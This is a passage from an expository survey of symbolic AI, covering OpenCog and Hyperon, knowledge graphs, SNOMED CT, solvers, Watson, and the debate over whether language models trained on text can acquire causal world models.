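Cyc's staff stopped using such numbers because people were making them up. PLN can derive them from counts where counts exist, so unlike Cyc it can give some estimate of how reliable a long chain of reasoning is. But each step relies on another assumption of the same kind, so errors can grow along the chain.

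The formula is also limited to Pearl's level of association. It estimates how many animals in the enclosure can fly, but can't predict what would happen to an animal that a keeper moved there. PLN's designers wrote separate rules for reasoning about causes.

### Learning a grammar from raw text

OpenCog's first language programs depended on hand-written rules, despite Goertzel's view of hand-coding. OpenCog split sentences into their parts with Link Grammar, a parser whose dictionary gives each word connectors like those of a jigsaw piece. In "The small kids play football", the word "kids" connects to "the" and "small" on its left and to "play" on its right. Another program, RelEx, then identified relations such as subject and object, and a third converted them into logical statements for the Atomspace.

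Vepstas and Goertzel wanted to replace the hand-written dictionary with one that a program learned from unlabelled text. They set out the plan in *Learning Language from a Large (Unannotated) Corpus* (2014), which proposed to learn meaning in a similar way to grammar. There was also a practical reason to replace the dictionary. *Programmatic Link Grammar Induction for Unsupervised Language Learning* (Glushchenko, Suarez and colleagues, 2019) points out that tools requiring human work exist only for the most popular languages.

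*June 2019 Mini Dictionaries* (Vepstas, 2019) describes how the learning worked. The program counted how often pairs of words occurred together and scored each pair by how far the count exceeded chance. For each sentence, it chose the links between words that gave the highest total score. It cut these provisional diagrams into single words with their connectors, counted the pieces over a huge amount of text, and grouped words that had similar connectors. The groups formed a new dictionary, which the parser could use on sentences it hadn't seen.

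Vepstas scored the result by comparing its links with those from the hand-written dictionary, with 1 meaning an exact match. A second team, under Anton Kolonin, had built its own version of the program, and Vepstas tested that version with provisional links from different sources.

| Source of the provisional links | 229 test sentences, mostly like those in old books | 1,832 sentences that parents said to children |
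|---|---|---|
| The hand-written dictionary itself | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Each word linked to its neighbours | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| A neural network | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Word-pair scores (Vepstas's own program, with a small vocabulary) | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The score in the first row rises to 0.97 on the book-like sentences if we leave out those with words outside the program's vocabulary. Vepstas called this a breakthrough because it showed that the later steps preserve whatever grammar goes in. He concluded that if an unknown grammar went in, the one that came out would have to be right. But this doesn't follow, because the 0.97 came from links that linguists' rules had already produced, and the provisional links might not contain the right grammar.

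The next two rows differ little on book-like text, which Vepstas saw as a second breakthrough. He thought it meant that the quality of the provisional links hardly mattered, because their errors would cancel out over enough text. A less hopeful reading is that a neural network did no better on this text than the crude rule of linking neighbours, and both scored far below the linguists' links. On the parents' sentences the crude rule nearly always failed, so the quality of the links clearly mattered there.

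Vepstas stressed that his results were very preliminary and that the hand-written dictionary was only the opinion of linguists. He resumed the work and published more papers on it in 2022.

Goertzel meanwhile turned to neural language models for help. *Guiding Symbolic Natural Language Grammar Induction via Transformer-Based Sequence Probabilities* (Goertzel, Suárez-Madrigal and Yu, 2020) calls learning a grammar without labels "in essence an unsolved problem" and proposes using BERT, a Google language model, to test candidate grammar rules. If a rule puts "the" and "small" before "kids", the program also tries the rule in reverse, which gives "kids small the". It keeps the rule if BERT assigns the reversed sentences a much lower probability.

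One trial used a six-word grammar with 15 correct rules and six wrong ones. The program rejected all six wrong rules, but also three correct ones, including one that allowed "the kids eat" with no object. The trial was tiny, but its division of labour is interesting. BERT already had much of the grammar in some form, and the symbolic program was meant to write it down as rules that people could read.

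Mikhaylovskiy (2022), in *On Unsupervised Training of Link Grammar Based Language Models*, gave a theoretical reason for the poor results. He considered the approach flawed because it starts from statistics about pairs of words and ignores the context in which each pair occurs, and he called its results "unimpressive". Large language models also learn from statistics about unlabelled text, but they use thousands of preceding words at once. Raw text therefore contains enough information about grammar, but OpenCog's method used only a small part of it, and the program also had to produce an explicit grammar.

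### The argument on the mailing list

In May 2024, members of the AGI mailing list, where Goertzel's projects had long been a regular topic, discussed what had gone wrong with OpenCog. Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, described it as a "hodgepodge" of a hand-coded parser, a toy vision system and a fuzzy-logic knowledge store that was supposed to connect these parts but never did. He added that OpenCog never had a knowledge base or a way to learn language.

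Rob Freeman agreed with most of this but corrected the last point. He replied that OpenCog did try to learn language, but made the mistake of trying to learn a grammar. He considered formal grammars of natural languages unlearnable. In his view, language models succeeded because their builders only tried to predict words.

OpenCog split text into words, then parsed it, then worked out the meaning. Mahoney replied that this order suited programming languages but not English. His examples were "I ate pizza with pepperoni", "with a fork" and "with Bob". All three have the same pattern of word types, but "with pepperoni" describes the pizza, while a fork is a tool and Bob is company. A parser cannot link the words correctly without information about what they mean. This objection applies Bar-Hillel's argument about the pen to grammar. It is a serious objection to the 2014 plan, although the plan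 did call for closely coupling the learning of grammar and meaning.

The grammar experiments show that Freeman was right about the facts, but his claim that grammars are unlearnable goes too far, since BERT could tell good word order from bad. The experiments did not find a compact set of rules that reproduced this ability. Freeman also expected language models to reach a dead end, and thought a network like OpenCog's might do better if its developers stopped looking for symbolic representations. Mahoney suspected that language models would make the new version of OpenCog irrelevant.

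### A virtual dog, a hedge fund and Sophia

OpenCog's developers list side projects on their organisation page, including a virtual dog that plays fetch, a financial trading company, work on genes, and predicting patients' risks from doctors' notes. They add that the commercial projects "don't pay the bills". A separate project put OpenCog components into an agent in the video game Minecraft. The agent learned patterns from experience and used PLN to reason about them.

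OpenCog's best-known application is Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics, where Goertzel was chief scientist. Sophia gave interviews around the world, and Saudi Arabia granted it citizenship in 2017. Goertzel explained that year that the robot sometimes recited prewritten text and sometimes chose from prepared replies, as a simple chatbot does. When it ran the team's research software, it could answer simple questions, such as whether a door was open. Its public appearances are therefore weak evidence of how well OpenCog understood language.

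In the README of their main repository, the OpenCog team describe it as a laboratory whose contents range "from well-polished to mostly-broken", and say that it is very far from general intelligence. They declared the repository obsolete as of 2021 and moved the working parts elsewhere. Vepstas went on developing the Atomspace and Link Grammar under the OpenCog name, but the original versions of PLN, MOSES and the attention system are listed as abandoned. Development of these ideas moved to a new system called Hyperon.

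### Starting again with Hyperon

By about 2020, OpenCog was hard to use and scale up. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected it to Torch, a neural network library, but the combination was inefficient because OpenCog was much slower than the networks. The developers decided to rebuild it almost from scratch.

OpenCog's developers first considered storing its knowledge in an existing graph database. Potapov explains in Goertzel and colleagues' paper that none could match patterns when both the query and the stored data contained blanks. Suppose the Atomspace, OpenCog's own database, contains "if x is human, then x is mortal", and somebody asks, "If Socrates is human, then what?" To answer, the program has to fill the blank in the stored rule with Socrates and the blank in the question with "Socrates is mortal".

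Hyperon does this in its own programming language, MeTTa. Goertzel had long thought that AI researchers should avoid inventing languages, because many had spent decades on the language and never built the AI. He and his colleagues created MeTTa anyway so that the program could inspect its own knowledge. A MeTTa program is stored in the Atomspace as nodes and links, so other programs can search it, reason about it and rewrite it, whereas a reasoning program cannot easily examine rules written in Python.

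One of Potapov's examples defines a frog as something that croaks and eats flies, and adds that frogs are green and that Fritz croaks and eats flies. When asked for something green, MeTTa finds Fritz. When asked whether Sam is green, it returns the unresolved condition, that Sam croaks and eats flies, instead of answering no.

This flexibility causes problems. Adam Vandervorst, another contributor, points out that MeTTa has no special words for defining functions, so a programmer can't always see what a statement is for. When the developers gave the comma a new meaning, another person's program stopped working.

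### Tokens and language models

Cyc had corporate backing and later government contracts. Much of Hyperon's support has come through SingularityNET, which Goertzel co-founded in 2017 and which raised money by selling a crypto token. The company wants to run AI services on a network that no single firm controls. Goertzel had proposed decentralised computing in the 1990s, and he jokes that if he had also thought of a currency, he would have invented Bitcoin and "Hyperon would be a far better funded project". In 2024 SingularityNET joined other crypto projects in the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance.

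The alliance has since released improved versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa. It also wants to use MeTTa for contracts on its own blockchain, according to IT Brief UK. A separate component, the Distributed AtomSpace, is meant for knowledge bases too large for one computer.

These announcements reach token holders as well as researchers, and a token's value depends on what buyers expect. Goertzel heads both SingularityNET and the AGI Society, according to DL Research's *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, and several of the project's papers appeared at the AGI conference, which he helped to start. The papers may still be right, but independent tests would be more useful than usual. The grammar scores are useful because they are specific and include failures, but they compare a learned grammar with a hand-written one, not OpenCog with other systems.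 Hyperon has no well-known score on any standard test of language or reasoning.

In 2023 the team argued that language models were weak at long chains of reasoning and at producing important new theorems. Models have since proved major open problems in mathematics, so this is no longer a good reason to prefer Hyperon. Potapov's other arguments hold up better. He wanted the system to learn explicit knowledge about real situations, which are richer than descriptions of them, and suggested treating language models as specialised modules controlled by a reasoning program.

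The designs of 2026 follow that suggestion. Video Highlight's *Hyperclaw*, an automatic summary of one of Goertzel's videos, describes HyperClaw, a program from February 2026 that coordinates language models, symbolic reasoners and other neural networks. The program keeps a structured record of its current task. It uses rules written in MeTTa to choose which component to run next, making quick decisions about single steps and slower ones about strategy. All the components share the same interface, so the program can use a language model and a logic program in the same way.

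In such a system, the language models could do the reading that RelEx and the learned grammars were supposed to do. One could easily test whether the symbolic part adds anything by giving the language models the same tasks with and without HyperClaw.

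## Which symbolic and knowledge-based systems survived?

Cyc and OpenCog were the most ambitious symbolic projects, and neither reached its goal. Less ambitious symbolic programs did much better. Search engines, hospitals, chip designers and banks depend on them, though few people who use these programs would call them AI.

### Agents that were supposed to book appointments

Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web in 1989, and it grew mainly as pages for people to read. In *The Semantic Web*, Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila (2001) proposed adding data that programs could use. In their opening story, Lucy's mother needs physical therapy. Lucy's software agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent and looks for well-rated clinics within 20 miles that the insurance covers. It then matches the clinics' free appointments with Lucy's and her brother's diaries.

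These agents would not have to understand English. Website owners would add statements called triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Dr Hartman, works at, this clinic". Each part would have its own web address to make its meaning clear. Otherwise, a company sending clowns to visit its customers might use their billing addresses and send the clowns to post office boxes. Shared documents called ontologies would define the terms and add rules, such as that an address is in the same state as its city. A program could then work out that Cornell University, which is in Ithaca, is in New York State.

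Five years later, Shadbolt, Berners-Lee and Hall conceded in *The Semantic Web Revisited* (2006) that the idea remained largely unrealised. The triples worked, but few people had a reason to write them. Berners-Lee and colleagues had imagined a clinic's office manager marking up its pages with off-the-shelf software. The clinic would gain nothing until patients had agents, and nobody would build the agents until many clinics had marked up their pages. A clinic could also lie about its ratings, and many companies wanted people to visit their websites because programs would skip the advertisements.

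Website owners did add such data once it could get them more prominent search listings, with prices or star ratings. This began in 2011, when Google, Microsoft and Yahoo introduced schema.org, a simple shared vocabulary that tens of millions of sites now use. Agents that can book appointments also exist today, but they use language models to read the same pages that people read.

### Freebase, Google and Wikidata

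A knowledge graph is a large collection of triples that describe things and how they are related. Freebase, which the company Metaweb opened to the public in 2007, let volunteers add triples about anything from planets to cocktails. Metaweb's former technology chief, John Giannandrea, contrasted Freebase with projects like Cyc in Xconomy's *Google Gets A Second Brain, Changing Everything About Search* (2012). "We explicitly avoided hard problems about reasoning or complicated logic structures," he said.

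Finding duplicates took the most work. If a new source mentions Harrison Ford, the database may already contain ten people of that name. Knowing that this one is a film actor narrows the choice, and a year of birth usually settles it. Matching therefore gets easier as the graph grows.

Google bought Metaweb in 2010 and used Freebase as a starting point for its Knowledge Graph. Google's *Introducing the Knowledge Graph* announced in 2012 that the graph held more than 500 million objects and 3.5 billion facts. The graph lets the search engine distinguish the Taj Mahal in India from the musician Taj Mahal, and answer questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. By 2020, Google reported over 500 billion facts about five billion entities. Search Engine Land's *Google's great clarity cleanup* (2025), written by a consultant who sells advice on the subject, estimates that Google deleted over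 3 billion entities in one week of June 2025, including about three-quarters of the events in the graph.

When Freebase stopped accepting edits in 2015, it had 3 billion facts about almost 50 million entities. Google offered the facts to Wikidata, a similar project that volunteers had been building since 2012 under the organisation behind Wikipedia. *From Freebase to Wikidata* (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2016) reports that Wikidata's editors refused an automatic import because Freebase had too many errors. For example, it listed the city of Boston as a person and gave a small French town a country code.

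Google's team instead loaded 14 million Freebase statements into a tool that showed them to editors one at a time to accept or reject. By January 2016, just over a hundred people had used it to make about 90,000 decisions, equal to less than 1% of the statements. Checking by hand had also held Cyc back.

Wikidata has grown to over 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*. Its statements record what sources claim, so they can contradict each other, for instance about a disputed border. Its main problem is the software that answers queries. Bluerasberry, who works on Wikidata at the University of Virginia, writes in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (2026) that this software has had no major update since 2015, when Amazon hired its developers. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation moved the data on scholarly articles, about a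 third of the items, to a separate query service to reduce the load. It plans to replace the software by summer 2027. Complex questions still need a query in a formal language, as Langlais points out in *Wikidata Search Traces* (2026), although language models can now search the graph for the user.

Google's graph and Wikidata mostly contain facts that somebody has published, such as dates and heights. ConceptNet, the best-known graph of common-sense knowledge, grew out of a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that began in 1999. The project collected more than a million English statements, such as "A coat is used for keeping warm", from over 15,000 volunteers. ConceptNet turned these statements into pairs of phrases joined by a small set of relations, including "used for" and "causes". By 2017 it had about 21 million links in many languages.

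Some of these links are causal, such as that spending time with friends causes happiness. But the phrases have no exact definitions, and ConceptNet doesn't record when each link holds, so a program cannot safely chain several links together. Researchers mostly used ConceptNet to give neural networks extra information about words. Language models trained on far more text have made this less necessary.

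### Sorting diseases by definition

SNOMED CT is a vocabulary for health records with more than 350,000 medical concepts. About 50 countries belong to the organisation that maintains it, and England's National Health Service requires it in patient records. Its authors define many of the concepts in formal logic, and a program works out from the definitions which concept falls under which. Here is a simplified example:

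1. Pneumococcal pneumonia is a pneumonia whose causative agent is *Streptococcus pneumoniae*.
2. Bacterial pneumonia is any pneumonia whose causative agent is a bacterium.
3. *Streptococcus pneumoniae* is a bacterium.

The program infers that pneumococcal pneumonia is a kind of bacterial pneumonia, though no author entered that link. A hospital that searches for patients with bacterial pneumonia will then also find those whose doctors recorded pneumococcal pneumonia.

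SNOMED CT's logic is much weaker than Cyc's. The part used for this sorting has no "not" and no "or", so a program can classify the whole vocabulary in under a minute. Cyc's designers wanted to express almost anything and accepted that the engine would sometimes fail to find an answer, while SNOMED CT's designers gave up some expressive power to get complete answers.

The logic guarantees only that the conclusions follow from the definitions. *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, a 2011 paper by Alan Rector and colleagues, takes its title from a mistake in which the anatomical definitions led the program to put parts of the foot in the pelvis. Including the relation "causative agent" doesn't give the program a causal model either. The program handles it like any other relation, so it cannot infer what would happen if a drug killed the bacteria.

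### Solvers and proof assistants

A solver looks for a way to satisfy a set of conditions, or shows that there is none. The conditions may be about numbers, times or colours. *Thinking big* (Scallan, 2026), an interview with constraint programming pioneer Gene Freuder, introduces the field with Sudoku. Each cell is a variable, the digits 1 to 9 are its possible values, and the rules limit the combinations. Freuder was told that French railways used constraint programming to schedule their locomotives.

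In a satisfiability solver, every variable is either true or false. Suppose a hospital needs a rota for Saturday, and Ann is a trainee who can work only under Cara's supervision. Ann and Cara also share the care of a child, so one of them must stay at home. That gives three conditions, which logicians call clauses:

1. Ann works or Bob works.
2. Ann does not work or Cara works.
3. Ann does not work or Cara does not work.

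A typical solver might proceed like this:

- It guesses that Ann works.
- By clause 2, Cara must work.
- By clause 3, Cara must not work, which is a contradiction.
- The solver takes back its guess and adds a new clause, that Ann does not work.
- By clause 1, Bob must work. All the clauses now hold, whether or not Cara works.

The added clause rules out four of the eight possible rotas at once. Ruling out many combinations together matters a great deal in larger problems, since 100 variables have more than 10^30 combinations. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every problem, but solvers often handle industrial problems with millions of variables, because once some variables are set, many clauses quickly force the values of others. If Bob were ill, the solver would find that no rota works, and the record of its steps would prove it.

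Chip designers use solvers to check that a faster version of a circuit does the same job as the original. The solver searches for an input on which the two give different outputs, and if it proves that none exists, the circuits are equivalent. Amazon's cloud business translates customers' access rules into logic and checks, for instance, whether a stranger could read a private file. Neha Rungta of Amazon reported in 2022 that the company ran about a billion such queries a day.

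A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematical proofs in a formal language. Its small core applies a few rules of logic and accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by one of them. The core checks the steps without having to find them, so either a person or a machine can write the proof. The library of the proof assistant Lean contains more than 200,000 theorems, and language models now write many proofs in Lean.

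Programmers use proof assistants too. The French computer scientist Xavier Leroy and colleagues used one to prove that their compiler, CompCert, doesn't change what a program does when it translates the program into machine instructions. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested widely used compilers on random programs and reported more than 325 bugs. The only errors they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover. This is unusually good evidence for a symbolic method, since the testers were independent and were looking for failures. However, the proof took years of specialist work, and a proof can only show that a program meets its written specification.

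### Business rules

Modern rule engines such as Drools use versions of a method from the software behind XCON. XCON's developers wrote its rules in a language created by Charles Forgy, whose method avoids comparing every rule with the stored facts at every step. It records which rules are partly satisfied, and when a fact changes, it rechecks only the rules that mention that fact.

Banks, insurers and government offices use rule engines to assess loans, claims and benefits. An insurer might have a rule that a person must review any application from a driver under 25 whose car has over 200 horsepower. Keeping such rules separate from the rest of the software lets staff change a limit without rewriting the program. The engine can also report which rule led to a refusal, which helps American lenders because they must tell rejected applicants the main reasons. Nobody publishes a reliable count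 of these systems, because companies have no reason to advertise them.

### Watson

IBM's Watson was the most famous program of its time to use knowledge bases. It competed on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where contestants buzz in to answer clues and lose money if they are wrong. Ferrucci (2013), who led the Watson team, recalls that it beat two former champions in a match that IBM recorded in January 2011 and that aired a month later.

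The method in Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, works by collecting many possible answers and weighing the evidence for each:

- Watson analyses the clue and searches encyclopedias, news articles and databases, all stored locally, for several hundred candidate answers.
- A quick test reduces these to about 100.
- Watson searches again for evidence about each remaining candidate, and more than 50 small programs score the evidence.
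- A trained model combines the scores into an estimate of how likely each candidate is to be right. Watson presses the buzzer only if its confidence is high enough.

One clue was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and Watson had found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A program that counts shared words scores Ford and Nixon about equally, as does one that looks for matching strings such as the date. A third works out who did what to whom, and favours Nixon. With made-up scores and weights, the result might be:

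| Evidence | Weight | Nixon | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Matching strings | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Who did what to whom | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Weighted total | | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Watson learned the weights from old clues with known answers, instead of the IBM team choosing them by hand, and used different weights for different types of clue. Some of the scoring programs were symbolic. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the main candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a program that reasons about dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

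Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues. The clues used so many different relations that recognising all the common ones would have helped with at most about a quarter of the clues. In an early test, a program that used only a database was more accurate than text search on the clues where it was most confident, but text search did better over all clues. Watson was therefore a statistical system that used knowledge bases as one source of evidence among many. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that no single algorithm dominated.

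IBM then tried to use Watson in medicine, with poor results. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it before doctors had used it to treat patients, according to a 2016 audit. Another product, Watson for Oncology, recommended cancer treatments. In 2018 the news site STAT reported that, according to internal IBM documents, some of its recommendations were unsafe and incorrect, and its developers had trained it on a small number of invented cases. IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022.

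Much of Watson's success on television came from a large supply of old clues with undisputed answers. Cancer care has no comparable data. Patients' records show which treatment a doctor chose and what happened next, but not what another treatment would have done, as with the kidney stones. A model trained to agree with doctors learns about their choices. A hospital would have to wait years to find out whether a recommendation was right.

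### What the survivors have in common

Most of the symbolic and knowledge-based systems that survived cover a bounded subject and use terms with exact meanings. People can check their answers, and the systems don't have to interpret ordinary language.

| System | Bounded subject | Exact meanings | Answers easy to check | No free text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | In wide use |
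| Solvers and proof assistants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In wide use |
| Business rule engines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In wide use |
| Google's Knowledge Graph | No | Partly | Yes | No | In wide use |
| Semantic Web agents | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Never arrived as promised |
| Watson in cancer care | Yes | Partly | No | No | Abandoned |
| Cyc | No | Partly | Rarely | No | Missed its goal |

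Google's Knowledge Graph doesn't fit this explanation. It covers everything people search for, programs extract some of its facts from web pages, and Google admits that no system of its size can be perfect. It succeeds because each answer depends on very few facts. A question about the height of a tower uses one triple, so a wrong triple spoils that answer and few others. If 95% of the triples are right, so are about 95% of such answers, but an argument that needs 20 triples would probably include a wrong one.

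The limit seems to apply to systems that reason in long chains from statements that are only usually true. Solvers and proof assistants can chain millions of steps because every step is exact, and knowledge graphs can tolerate unreliable facts because they chain only a few. Cyc needed long chains of such statements, as common sense also seemed to.

A program can also meet most of the conditions and still fail. MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics, covered a narrow subject and asked the doctor specific questions. In a 1979 test on ten cases of meningitis, specialists who didn't know which advice came from the program rated MYCIN's advice at least as highly as that of Stanford's experts. No hospital adopted it for routine use. A consultation could take half an hour of typing, when patients' records were still on paper. Banks' rule engines today have a much easier job because the applicant has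 already filled in the form.

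## Can a system trained on text acquire a causal model of the world?

Symbolic programs get their causal knowledge from people, who write it down as a restaurant script or a rule about what makes parents smile. Language models are trained without such handwritten rules. Training adjusts a model's parameters until it predicts text well, and researchers disagree about whether a causal model can form in the process. Such a causal model would have to predict the effects of actions correctly, including actions that the training text never described.

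### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and message each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and gradually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

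For a while A notices nothing, because most of the messages are small talk. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks for help. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't work out what would happen if A used the sticks in a given way, and its answer is useless.

The story rests on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what the speaker wants to achieve. A text contains only the words, so a learner trained only on text has no access to what they relate to. Bender and Koller accept that additional data, such as pictures, could supply it.

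The bear is a weak example because the octopus has overheard two people chatting, whereas a large language model trains on a huge amount of text, including advice about bears. Today's chatbots answer A's question sensibly. We could replace the bear with an emergency that nobody has written about, but then we would need to know whether the octopus could work out from millions of other texts how sticks and animals behave, which is the point in dispute.

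Even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, their argument doesn't settle whether a system trained on text can acquire a causal model. An octopus that never connects the word "bear" with the animal might still have learned that running away tends to make the thing called a bear give chase, and it could use that to advise A well. *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018, and notes that the claim about meaning has caused "outright confusion". One reason may be that people confuse the question about meaning with the question about causes.

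### Two machines with the same log

A mathematical objection starts from the difference between seeing and doing. Suppose a machine has a red lamp and a green lamp, and a clerk notes every minute which of them are on. Over 100 typical minutes the log contains:

| | Green on | Green off |
|---|---|---|
| Red on | 72 | 8 |
| Red off | 8 | 12 |

At least two kinds of wiring would produce this log. In machine 1, the red lamp is on 80% of the time at random, and the green lamp responds to it. Green is on 90% of the time when red is on and 40% when red is off. In machine 2 the colours are swapped, so red responds to green with the same percentages.

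If somebody unplugs the red lamp, the green lamp will be on 40% of the time in machine 1. In machine 2 it will still be on 80% of the time, because there the green lamp does not depend on the red one. The clerk could not work out which machine is in the room from logs made before the lamp was unplugged, however many there were.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) generalises this example in its causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every causal system, no number of observations is enough on its own to answer every question about interventions. "Almost" here means that if we chose the system's probabilities at random, the chance of hitting an exception would be zero. People can still answer such questions by adding assumptions, as in the kidney stone calculation.

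If a language model only ever observes, it seems to be in the clerk's position.

### Causal parrots

Language models nevertheless answer many causal questions correctly. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) suggest that the models can do this because text can contain facts about a causal system as well as data from it. For example, an engineer's manual might contain the sentence "unplugging the red lamp usually turns off the green one". A program that predicts text can learn that this sentence tends to follow questions about unplugging the red lamp, and so give the right answer by association alone. Zečević and colleagues conclude that language models recite causal knowledge and "cannot be causal" themselves. They add that the models they tested did not even recite it well.

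*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested whether models do better on causal statements they saw in training, as they should if they only recite their training text. The test used sentences from medical abstracts. Half came from a collection on which six of the seven models had trained, and the other half were newer. Each model had to decide whether a sentence expressed a direct cause, a hedged one, a correlation or no relationship. The six models got between 17% and 25% right, no better than guessing, and did equally well on old and new sentences.

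Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues concluded that the models lack structured causal knowledge. But the models were small and old, and they failed both halves of the test, so there was no success that could be attributed to recitation. The researchers also acknowledge that a model rarely memorises a sentence after seeing it once.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of the parrot argument in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*. They hold that language models reproduce patterns of explanation that people put into the training text, without making any inferences. For example, they say that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. It surely would, but so would a person who had read nothing else, so the example shows that a model depends on the quality of its text. Floridi and colleagues also claim that the models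 lack explicit representations of causality, which researchers can test by examining the networks.

Answering causal questions correctly does not by itself show that a system has a causal model. Pearl proposed a "mini-Turing test", in which a program is given a simple story and must answer causal questions about it as well as a three-year-old. In *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, the philosopher Justin Tiehen expects language models to pass eventually, but argues that they could do so without grasping what an intervention is.

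### What text adds to observation

Pearl gave up the simplest form of the mathematical objection after ChatGPT appeared, because text can include reports of interventions as well as observations. In the lamp example, the clerk's log may contain a note that an electrician unplugged the red lamp for an hour and that the green one was on for 24 of those 60 minutes, which is enough to identify machine 1.

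In the interview *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), Pearl described trying ChatGPT on an example from his book. A captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held back. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered that the second rifleman's shot would have been enough. Pearl gave this answer an A+ but still maintained that the program has no causal model. He expected it to need the same prompting for a problem about inoculations that had the same structure.

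Text may also help without describing any intervention. A reader commenting on *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* points out that observing a process in finer detail requires fewer assumptions. For instance, someone who could see the current inside the machine would know which lamp drives the other. The theorem still applies, but observing more variables leaves less in doubt.

Text contains evidence about interventions, but people write about their actions selectively. If doctors report only the treatments they chose and the patients they chose them for, a program trained on the reports will learn from confounded data. Nobody has proved how much of the world's causal structure can be recovered from text.

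A system that acts can also produce its own evidence. Training by trial and reward is a form of intervention, and Pearl placed it at "level one and three-fourths" of his hierarchy. He argued that a chess program can learn from many games that one move works better than another, but can infer nothing about a third move it hasn't tried. This claim is too strong, because chess programs routinely choose good moves in positions they have never seen, using networks that generalise from similar ones. Mathematicians can study what a system must contain to generalise well.

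### Betting on the lamps

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that a system which copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment consists of variables with a limited number of values, and a causal model describes how they affect one another.
- The agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect those variables. Reading an X-ray fits this description, but driving a car doesn't.
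- No single decision is best in every situation.
- The agent makes good decisions after any of a large set of changes, without further training. A change fixes or transforms one or more variables, or picks at random among several such changes. The agent may be told which change has occurred.

Their proof shows how to extract the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether the green lamp is on, and wins a dollar if it is right. We don't know which machine it is betting on, and the agent never tells us any probabilities.

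1. We tell the agent that somebody has forced the red lamp on. Green is then usually on in either machine, so it bets on "on".
2. We tell it that somebody has forced red on and green off. It bets on "off".
3. We offer a mixture, in which the first change happens with probability *q* and the second one otherwise. As we raise *q* from 0 to 1, the agent must switch from "off" to "on" at some point. In machine 1 the green lamp is on with probability 0.9*q*, so a perfect agent switches when 0.9*q* = 0.5, which is at *q* = 0.56. In machine 2 the probability is 0.8*q*, and it switches at 0.63.
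4. We do the same with the red lamp forced off. In machine 1 green is now on only 40% of the time, so the agent bets on "off", and we mix in a change that forces green on. It switches at 0.83. In machine 2 forcing the red lamp off makes no difference to the green one, so the agent switches at 0.63 as before.

Each switching point gives us the probability that green is on after somebody forces the red lamp on or off. Red affects green exactly when these two probabilities differ. In general, the proof works backwards from the variables that directly determine the reward and recovers everything that affects it. If the agent is slightly imperfect, the errors in the recovered model are roughly proportional to the agent's losses, and weak causal links may be missing.

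Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a new treatment. To judge their risks correctly without first experimenting on them, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms. Conversely, an agent with the right causal model can work out good decisions after any such change. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that is given a causal model in which each change in the environment is represented as an intervention.

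The theorem's premise is very demanding. To make good decisions after every possible change, an agent must know a great deal about interventions, and Richens and Everitt show that this knowledge implicitly contains the rest. They do not show that any existing system meets the premise. They also point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. An agent that had only read the clerk's log would therefore place some of these bets wrongly, as the causal hierarchy theorem implies.

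### A robot and a sticky door

The 2024 theorem excludes decisions that affect the environment, and so excludes most of what people call acting. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and that the agent can see which state it is in. It also assumes that the agent accepts goals consisting of up to *n* steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, and that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

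Richens and colleagues again learn from the agent's choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of a robot's pushes. We let the robot choose between two goals, and its first action commits it to one. It can aim for the door to open at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or more than *k* times. If *k* is 50, a capable robot chooses "more than 50". If *k* is 90, it chooses "at most 90". Its choice changes when *k* is near 70, so we can infer the door's probability of opening from the robot's behaviour.

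If P is the true probability of some result of an action, the estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

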